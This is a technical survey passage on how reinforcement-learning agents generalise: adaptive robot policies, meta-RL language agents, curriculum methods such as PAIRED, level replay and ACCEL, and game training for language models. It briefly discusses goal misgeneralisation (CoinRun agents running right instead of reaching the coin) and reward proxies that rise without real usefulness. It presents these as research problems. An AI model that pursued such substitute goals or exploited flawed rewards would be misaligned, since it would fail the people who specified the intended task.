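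The researchers tested the policy in simulation on models of ten real robots that were not in the training set, and measured how far each robot got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. A network with a simpler type of memory, trained in the same way, averaged 0.37. A third policy, which received a description of each robot's body but had a short memory, averaged 0.78. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.87 for the policy with the long memory. The description evidently could not replace a longer memory of how the body moved.

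On real robots, the policy walked on three legs after the researchers locked one knee, and switched from rolling to walking after they locked the wheels. It had not trained with locked knees. These results are for walking and rolling, where a simulator can easily generate very varied practice. Liu and colleagues expect the method to extend to other skills for which a simulator can generate a similar amount of practice.

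### Language agents that try again

Language models can adapt in the same way, since the text they have already read and written serves as a memory. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced a training method called LaMer. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, then starts again with the reflection in view. If $g^{(n)}$ is the return from attempt $n$, counting from 0, training maximises the expected value of

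$$G = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n}\, g^{(n)},$$

where $N$ is the maximum number of attempts and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later attempts count.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. A familiar plan works half the time, but the agent learns nothing if it fails. An experiment works only 30% of the time, but if it fails, the agent learns enough to succeed 90% of the time on the second attempt. The familiar plan is better if only the first attempt counts. But if the second attempt's reward is discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the familiar plan is worth $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ and the experiment is worth $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.68$, so training favours the experiment.

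Jiang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on two puzzle games, Sokoban and MineSweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table compares the model's success rates with those it reached under the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
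| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

LaMer did much better than ordinary training within three attempts, but on MineSweeper and Webshop it did worse on the first attempt. Ordinary training would be better for these two tasks if the agent needs to succeed the first time. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because each attempt has to wait for the one before it.

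The researchers tested transfer with ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. They trained the model on four kinds of chore and tested it on two others. LaMer raised success from 58.1% to 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on putting away two objects. The gains are substantial, but the new chores take place in the same simulated household and resemble the old ones, which included heating an object.

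*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that a model trained across repeated attempts matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in environments it had never seen. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents against a pool of opponents so that they can learn an opponent's habits over several games. It assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy throughout, and an opponent that also adapted would be harder to learn. *Connect the Dots* (2026) concludes that even leading language models still fall short when they have to work out an unfamiliar environment while acting in it.

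### When adaptation fails

An adaptive policy can only choose among the responses it has learned. The Adaptive Agent could not work out how to use a tool because its training had not included the right response, whereas ANYmal coped with mud and a heavy load. Such limits are hard to predict from the training ranges alone.

Adaptation also requires evidence that the agent can gather safely. Suppose the probing push has a probability $p$ of knocking over the robot, which would subtract 1,000 points and end the task. The adaptive policy then averages $95(1-p) - 1000p$, which is less than the cautious push's 66.7 once $p$ exceeds about 2.6%. A robot that tests the ground at the edge of a cliff by stepping on it takes a far greater risk than that.

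Conditions can change too quickly for the memory to follow. Averaging noisy readings reduces random error, but the older readings may no longer apply. Suppose each friction reading has a random error of 1 unit and the true value rises by 0.1 between readings. An average of six readings has a random error of about 0.41 and lags behind the latest true value by 0.25. With 25 readings, the random error falls to 0.2 but the lag grows to 1.2. A trained network can give recent readings more weight, but it still needs time to detect a change. Rapid Motor Adaptation updates its estimate ten times a second from half a second of history, during which a robot walking at 0.35 metres per second covers about 17 centimetres. The robot may therefore have crossed a narrow strip of ice before the history contains much evidence of it. In the simulated tests, conditions changed about once a second on average,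 which was slow enough for the method to help.

An agent that learns across attempts needs to be able to try again. In LaMer's training, every attempt at a task starts from the same state. In the real world, a shopper can sometimes return a wrong order, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage. An agent that has learned to experiment freely because its mistakes are erased may therefore need a different balance between experimentation and caution when mistakes last.

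### Learning after deployment

All of these policies keep their weights fixed in use. Silver and Sutton instead favour letting training continue in the real world. This can add responses that the original training lacked, and the agent keeps what it learns even after its memory fills up or is reset. Experiments by Bauer and colleagues suggest how much further training can help. They trained a copy of the Adaptive Agent further on the test tasks and used its score as an approximate ceiling. The agent with fixed weights approached this ceiling on many tasks, but only after several attempts.

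For a robot, the main difficulty is gathering the experience. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that collects new runs in the test conditions and uses their rewards to search for better values of the eight numbers, without changing the policy's weights. It needed 40,000 samples and succeeded in 41.7% of simulated runs, a lower rate than that of the policy that did not adapt. The conditions kept changing, which put a slow method at a disadvantage, and the result might differ for a lasting change such as a worn joint. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot that can't yet walk on rocks would fall often while collecting the data, and that even three to five minutes of such walking may be impractical.

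Continued training also needs a reward, which is seldom as clear in the real world as in a game. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, further training can increase the reward a policy earns without making the policy more useful. A student policy for a walking robot needs no reward in use, because it infers the conditions from the robot's joints.

Kirk and colleagues expect people to repeat a safety audit after every change to a policy, which is difficult if the policy changes every day. Auditing is easier if the weights are fixed, but a policy with a memory can still act differently in the same situation after different experiences, so an audit would have to include long and unusual histories as well as unusual situations. Clearing the memory returns a policy with fixed weights to a state that people have already tested, while undoing a change to the weights requires a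 saved copy of the old ones.

The Swift racing drone's engineers took a middle course, retraining the policy in a corrected simulator between real flights. This avoids trial and error on the real machine and leaves time to test each new version before it is used, but the policy can't learn anything lasting between updates. For language agents that work over long periods, *Connect the Dots* treats it as an open design question whether learning should change the text in the agent's memory, the model's weights or both.

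## Choosing which environments to train on

Practice on a real machine is slow and risky, so most policies still learn mostly in levels that a program generates. Domain randomisation draws those levels at random, but agents learn almost nothing from many of them. Researchers have developed several ways to select or build more useful levels.

### Why random levels waste training

Reinforcement learning compares attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so it has little to compare if every attempt at a level succeeds or every attempt fails. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. A program built each terrain from eight settings, such as slope, stair height and gap width. When the program drew these settings at random from their full ranges, three of the robots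 solved no more than 5% of the levels under any method. A robot that trains only on such terrain will mostly fail.

Random levels can also be too alike. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in mazes made of blocks and found that randomly placed blocks seldom form walls. If each square has a one-in-four chance of holding a block, a particular wall of six blocks appears in only about one maze in 4,000. An agent could practise in thousands of these mazes and rarely have to find its way around a wall.

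### Regret

The regret of a policy on a level is the best score achievable there minus the score the policy gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \theta) - J(\pi, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $J$ is the average return, as before. Consider an agent that could train on any of three levels.

| Level | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
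| Mastered | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Hard | 30 | 100 | 70 |

An adversary that chooses training levels to minimise the agent's score picks impossible ones, from which the agent can learn nothing. An adversary can instead maximise regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. It then picks levels that are hard but solvable, because regret is zero on a level where no agent could score any better.

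Dennis and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversary on a simulated hopping robot, letting each apply forces to the robot's joints. When they lifted the limits on the adversaries' strength, the score-minimising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

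Usually nobody knows the best possible score on a level. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent to estimate it.

1. A neural network, the designer, builds a maze by placing the agent, the exit and then the blocks one at a time.
2. Two agents each attempt the maze several times. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist stands in for the best possible player.
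3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The algorithm trains the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the designer to raise it. The designer then builds another maze.

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0. It gets more reward for a maze slightly beyond the protagonist's ability than for one far beyond it. Suppose the antagonist can solve one maze in 8 moves and another in 12, and the protagonist can't solve either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated regrets are about 0.48 and 0.31, so the designer gets more reward for the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the designer has to build a harder one.

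Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the exit in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a designer that tried to minimise their score and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each percentage comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the exact values are uncertain, but training on random mazes clearly prepared the agents badly.

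The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the antagonist plays. If the protagonist scores 30 on the hard level and the antagonist scores 40, PAIRED estimates a regret of 10 instead of 70. The designer can also exploit differences between the two agents that have nothing to do with skill. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED's designer for a car-racing game drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist ended up driving poorly even on easy tracks.

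### What minimax regret guarantees

In theory, PAIRED leads to a policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \; \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta).$$

This is called a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Suppose every success earns between 80 and 100 points, every failure earns between 0 and 10, and at least one policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is never more than 20. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 70 there, so it can't be the minimax-regret policy. The proof requires the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure, here 70 points, to be larger than the spread among successes or among failures.

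Maximising the average score gives no such assurance, and neither does maximising the worst score if one level is impossible.

The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither the protagonist nor the team of antagonist and designer could do better by changing strategy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never reach such an equilibrium. If the antagonist and designer are each doing their best separately but not as a team, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist performs badly.

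### Replaying useful levels

A simpler approach is to generate levels at random and return to the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes a way to do this without a second agent or control over the generator.

1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm trains on the result.
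3. The program scores the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn there.
4. When the program replays a level, it favours those with high scores and those it has not used for a long time.

The probability of replaying level $l$ is

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l) + \rho\,P_C(l),$$

where $P_S$ depends on the level's rank by score and $P_C$ on the number of episodes since the agent last played it. In the Procgen games, $\rho$ was 0.1 and $P_S$ was proportional to the rank raised to the power −10. These settings are close to always choosing the top level, which receives about 90% of replays until its score falls. The second term matters because a level's score changes only when the agent plays it. A level that was too hard an hour ago may now be just right, but its old score would keep it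 near the bottom. The method improved results only when the program used both terms.

Agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games. Averaged across the games, agents that used level replay scored 28% more on new levels than agents that practised on all 200 equally often. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 games. Combining level replay with a method that alters the training images raised the gain to 76%. All the agents had the same 200 levels per game, so performance on new levels depends on how often an agent practises on each level as well as on how many levels there are.

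Jiang, Dennis and colleagues later connected replay to the theory of minimax regret. They replaced the score with an estimate of regret and proved that training on the new random levels can weaken the guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $q$ of training uses random levels, a policy's worst regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to $2q$. When $q$ is one half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Their robust version therefore uses new levels only to measure regret and trains the policy only on replayed ones.

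The robust version discards half of the agent's experience when the program replays levels half the time, yet the policies improved. On replicas of 20 Formula One circuits, it drove better than the original despite training on half as much data. In the mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion. Selecting from random levels was evidently more efficient there than training a network to design levels.

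### Editing levels and evolving them

Generating levels at random becomes less efficient as the number of settings grows. If a useful terrain needs each of eight settings to be in the upper half of its range, only one random terrain in 256 qualifies. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) uses this argument to support ACCEL, a method that edits levels that have already proved useful.

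ACCEL starts with simple levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. After the agent has trained on some of them, ACCEL makes small random changes to copies and keeps the copies with the highest estimated regret. In Gilewicz and colleagues' version for walking robots, each edit shifts two of the eight terrain settings by at most a tenth of their range. Difficult terrain can therefore develop gradually from easy terrain, so the program doesn't have to find all eight values at once.

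A program that keeps choosing high-regret levels may collect many near-copies of the same one. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes two remedies: measuring how much environments differ, or favouring those that lead the agent into states and actions it has rarely tried.

An earlier method, POET, trains many agents at once. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested it on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the process as three repeated steps.

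1. **Create.** The program randomly alters courses whose agents have reached a minimum score, which produces new courses.
2. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** The program tests every agent on every course. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The third step can help an agent that is stuck with a poor gait, since a gait developed on another course may be a better starting point. POET solved many courses that the researchers could not solve by training on them directly or by gradually raising the difficulty towards a chosen course. But testing every agent on every course takes a lot of computation, since 20 agent-course pairs need 400 tests. POET also rewards each agent for success on its own course, so it produces specialists rather than one policy for unfamiliar courses.

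### Levels that an agent solves only sometimes

Regret has a weakness even when it is known exactly. If a level is solvable but far too hard, the agent always fails and its regret is as high as it can be, although it has no successes to learn from. An alternative is to choose levels that the agent solves some of the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the learnability of the level is

$$p(1-p).$$

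A level's learnability is the agent's success rate on it multiplied by its failure rate. The success rate is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the failure rate is how much room there is for improvement. Learnability is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 10%, and highest, at 0.25, when the success rate is 50%.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual estimates of regret were worse than researchers had assumed. One such estimate subtracts the return the agent predicts from the best return it has achieved on the level. If the agent has never solved the level, that best return is 0, so the estimate can't show that the level is solvable. If the agent always scores 100, the maximum, but predicts only 80, the estimate is 20 although the true regret is 0.

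Rutherford and colleagues checked two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated navigation task, in which a wheeled robot senses obstacles with a laser. Neither estimate identified the levels the robot solved only sometimes. One was slightly higher on levels the robot solved more often, and the other varied so much that it could also be high on levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot predicts its returns poorly because it sees little of its surroundings.

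Their own method measures success directly. By default, it tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels after every 50 rounds of training and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the next training levels come from this set, and the rest are random. To compare methods, the researchers found the levels on which each policy did worst, then reran it on them so that bad luck in the first run would not count against it.

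In the single-robot task, the methods did about equally well on average across all levels, but policies trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels than the other policies did on theirs. Choosing levels for learnability also gave better results when four robots had to avoid each other, and in two kinds of grid world. But in one of those grid worlds, most methods did about equally well on mazes that people had designed.

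In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues also tested regret itself, apart from its estimates. A program that was given the true regret and could choose only among solvable levels did as well as their own method. It did badly when it scored all levels, including impossible ones, by failure rate. Regret therefore seems to be a sound basis for choosing levels if one can measure it. To improve the estimate, *TRACED* (2025) adds the agent's error in predicting what happens next.

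Learnability has limits too. It requires a clear distinction between success and failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only where the same actions always have the same result. If a coin toss decides a level, every policy succeeds half the time, so the level has the maximum learnability, 0.25, even though its regret is 0 because no policy can do better.

### A comparison on walking robots

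Most of these experiments used mazes and simple games. Gilewicz and colleagues compared the methods on their five simulated robots, with five training runs for each combination. They included a standard robotics method that measures neither regret nor learnability. It makes a terrain slightly harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and slightly easier when they cover less than half of the distance they should.

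The table shows success rates for two of the robots. The random levels were at a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out levels contained structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had used in training.

| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
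| Step-by-step difficulty | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Just making the random training levels easier nearly doubled Go1's success on random levels and almost tripled Barkour's, so part of ACCEL's advantage may come from starting with easy levels rather than from using regret. An easy start was not enough for the held-out terrain, where the robots did better if their training got harder as they improved.

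No method was best everywhere. The step-by-step method was among the best in 13 of 20 comparisons and ACCEL in 11, while random levels from the full range were never among the best. One variant of PAIRED almost never succeeded on the Go2 robot but led every comparison on Spot. On three of the five robots, the method with the highest score on random levels did not have the highest score on held-out terrain. These results apply to one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training, and performance on Go1 and Barkour was still improving when training ended. The learnability method changed only the score used in level replay, so it differed from Rutherford and colleagues' version.

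### Amplifying levels that separate two goals

Selecting levels by regret can also help with goal misgeneralisation. In the CoinRun experiments, the agents learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Such an agent has high regret on a level with the coin somewhere else, so a program that looks for high regret should select that level often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works under ideal conditions. As before, let returns lie between 0 and 1. If a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, then on any distribution of levels $\Lambda$,

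$$J(\pi, \Lambda) \geq \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof relies on the policy being able to tell which level it is in, which means some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret on all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels. In the earlier numerical example, where $\varepsilon$ was 0.03, ordinary training could produce a policy that lost more than 0.45 in use, whereas minimax regret limits the loss to 0.03.

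The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the levels with the highest regret. If it finds levels with less regret, the bound weakens in proportion to the shortfall. The reward must also be correct on unusual levels. If the policy can't observe everything about its level, the bound must include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

To find out how real training compares, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three grid games in which a mouse could learn a substitute goal. They varied the share of training levels, from 0.001% to 10%, that distinguished this goal from the intended one.

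- **Cheese in a corner.** The substitute goal is the corner where the cheese usually is. Domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse reliably learned to go to it. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The substitute goal is the dish. Here 1% of levels with the cheese and dish apart was enough even for domain randomisation.
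- **Keys and chests.** Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys was a good substitute for opening chests. Domain randomisation again needed about 10% of levels to have 10 keys and 3 chests.

In most cases, the regret-based methods trained agents on the unusual levels far more often than those levels occurred at random. The most reliable combination was ACCEL with the true regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each level. Agents trained this way learned the intended goal in all three games, even at the lowest nonzero share of unusual levels.

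ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests when it used an estimate of regret instead of the true value. The estimate relied on the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level. When chests are rare, an agent seldom opens them all by chance, so the program underestimated the regret on the levels that mattered. Level replay also failed when unusual levels were so rare that the program hardly ever generated one. ACCEL could succeed even if the original distribution contained no unusual levels, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

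### Broader and generated worlds

Widening the range of tasks can also make useful levels more likely. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, the generator that later supplied tasks for the Adaptive Agent. XLand's tasks include multiplayer games. Agents trained there in successive generations, each starting by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. The paper reports broad ability on held-out tasks, with few complete failures. Those tasks also came from XLand, as did the Adaptive Agent's tests. *Kinetix* (2024) also aims to produce general agents, using open-ended control tasks in simulated physics.

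Learned world models could further widen the range of training environments. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so the agent can practise inside it as in a simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an interactive world from a written description. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies level replay to environments generated by a world model, so the agent returns to those it can still learn from.

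World models also have a reality gap, and selecting by regret could make it worse. Suppose a generated world mistakenly lets a player walk through a wall. An antagonist that finds this flaw will score far more than a protagonist that goes around the wall, so the world appears to have high regret. The program will then select that world often and train the protagonist to walk through walls. Success inside generated worlds is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless someone also tests the policy elsewhere.

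### What the generator can express

Every method here depends on someone deciding what can vary between levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that their methods can't produce policies for a new setting if the available levels don't resemble it closely enough, and that choosing what to vary can be hard. A partial resemblance can be enough. Their racing generator could not produce tracks as intricate as the Formula One circuits, but it could produce sharp bends, and the policies applied what they had learned on those bends to the circuits.

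For some tasks the main obstacle is the generator itself. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel point out that a completely faithful simulation of driving would have to include realistic drivers, and producing those is the problem that training was meant to solve. Even in a simple game, selection cannot make up for levels that the generator never produces. If CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, running to the right has no regret on any level it can produce, so no method of choosing among those levels will reveal that an agent has learned to run right instead of to reach the coin.

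## Language models trained on games

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, so everything they could do in a new maze or on a new floor came from practice. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which includes arithmetic, the rules of poker and advice on shopping. If it then practises a game and gets better at mathematics, it may have learned a new skill from the game or only begun to use one it already had.

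Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of maths problems, but only half of its answers are in a format that the marking program accepts. It scores 30%. Practice at a game that accepts moves only in a fixed format might raise the share of accepted answers to 90%. The model would then score 54% without being able to solve any new problems. This improvement is useful, but it can't raise the score above the 60% that pretraining made possible, and a few examples of the right format might achieve the same.

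### How SPIRAL trains a model by self-play

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three text games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which has two players, three cards and one round of betting.

1. The program picks a game and tells the model the position and which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program carries out the move and asks the same model to reply as the other player.
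3. When the game ends, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
4. The training algorithm makes everything a player wrote more likely if that player did better than usual, and less likely if it did worse.

"Usual" depends on the game and the role. For each game $G$ and player $p$, the program keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the reward $R_p$ and subtracts it to get the advantage $A_{G,p}$:

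$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses has recently averaged 0.3, and the second −0.3. A draw then counts as −0.3 for the first player and 0.3 for the second, who did better than expected from the weaker position. When the researchers left out these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

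Training on a game makes reasoning that precedes a win more likely, although nobody grades the reasoning itself. This is how a game could change the way a model approaches a maths problem.

### Gains on eight reasoning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general academic knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the two Qwen3 models in the table. The table gives average scores.

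| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play produced the highest average score for every model, although Llama did better with imitation on two of the eight benchmarks. The three models with large gains were all base models, which have had pretraining but little or no training in following instructions. The other two, already tuned for instructions or reasoning, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Llama had plenty of room to improve, so a high starting score can't explain its small gain.

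A copy of Qwen3-4B-Base that played only Kuhn poker averaged 43.4. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from a game with three cards, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics but could have taught it to work more methodically.

Liu and colleagues looked for such habits by having GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model went through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

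Case-by-case analysis thus seems to have carried over almost completely, and expected-value calculation much less. But far more maths problems can be divided into cases than involve chance, so a model that had kept both skills would still use case-by-case analysis more often. Even if a habit is common in both games and maths, the model may have learned it in pretraining rather than from the games.

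The choice of opponent mattered too. Models trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, won none of their games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, but their reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Training against random moves did not help. Liu and colleagues conclude that the opponent has to keep improving, because models eventually learn tricks that work only against a fixed one. The models that faced Gemini also had few early wins to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

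### Pictures, graded reasoning and a hundred games

This kind of transfer can also happen without self-play. *Play to Generalize* (2025) describes ViGaL, which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, on the game Snake and a rotation puzzle. The model improved at maths problems with pictures, and it beat a model trained specifically for reasoning by an average of 5.4% on a set of tests covering many academic subjects. It also kept its general visual abilities, which other models often lost when trained on maths.

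SPIRAL rewards any reasoning that comes before a win, including rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward only the kind that might transfer. GPT-4 grades the reasoning in each game in two ways. A coefficient $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and a score $\psi$, between −1 and 1, measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. Training then uses

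$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

If the player wins and $A_{\text{game}}$ is 0.7, the result can be as high as 0.9 if the player enumerated cases and developed the analysis during the game, but it can be −0.2 if the player relied on card lore and repeated itself. A drawback of the formula is that when $\varphi$ is 0, a loss no longer discourages the rule of thumb that caused it.

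Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. The model's score on a larger programming test rose by about 10 points to 77.9%.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built *GlyphBench*, a collection of over 360 tasks, including puzzles and arcade games, that shows each position as a grid of text symbols with a legend. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the tasks and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems generated by programs. The trained model scored 63.48%, higher than the original model and higher than copies trained on mathematics or on code. The result may depend on the test, because Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and simple games, which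 make it more similar to GlyphBench than an ordinary maths exam would be.

### Training in one environment and acting in another

Unlike a model answering a maths problem, a language agent has to act, read the result and act again. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents transfer these skills between environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used five text environments: Webshop, the simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, based on crafting in Minecraft; ALFWorld, a household simulator; and BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment and tested each copy in all five.

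| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Score in Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | – | – | 28.59 |
| Webshop | +57.91 | +4.75 | 86.50 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | 47.07 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | 38.30 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | 10.25 |

The agents improved by about 41 points on average in the environments they had trained in and by 3.4 points in other environments. They generalised well within a single environment, though. An agent trained only on Webshop's easier tasks improved by 60.1 points on the harder ones.

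The largest gain between environments was on Webshop, where the model's score rose by more than 18 points after training on SearchQA. A plausible explanation is that the trained model searched for the important details, whereas the original model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box.

Training on BabyAI instead lowered the 7B model's score in Webshop. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and argue that the agent came to depend on the list. If so, the list was a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. This can't be the whole explanation, because BabyAI training raised a smaller 3B model's Webshop score from 15.30 to 28.36. The 3B model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.19 to 4.50. The 7B model's average change was negative only because of Webshop, as its scores in the other three environments rose by 1.8 points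 on average.

Much of this problem disappears when engineers can train the agent in the environment where it will work. An agent trained in Webshop and then in TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only in TextCraft, and its Webshop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them.

Training a model on one game may not help it play another that looks similar to a person. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid, and tested it on FrozenLake, which involves crossing a small grid without falling into a hole. It succeeded in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 17.2% for an untrained model. A model trained on small Sokoban boards with one box succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts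 on a larger board with two, compared with 0.1% for a baseline trained on the larger boards. By contrast, Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved results in other games, planning problems and Webshop.

### Whether the games teach anything new

At least some of SPIRAL's gains in games come from learning the answer format. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses and 21.5% of its games of Kuhn poker, while a program that moved at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. The untrained model was probably making many invalid moves. At Pig Dice, a game of rolling for points, it won 0.2% of its games, and a copy trained only on noughts and crosses won 97.6%, though that training can't have taught it much about dice. An instruction-tuned model won an average of 57.6% of its games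 across six games, nearly as much as the 59.5% won by the model trained on three of them.

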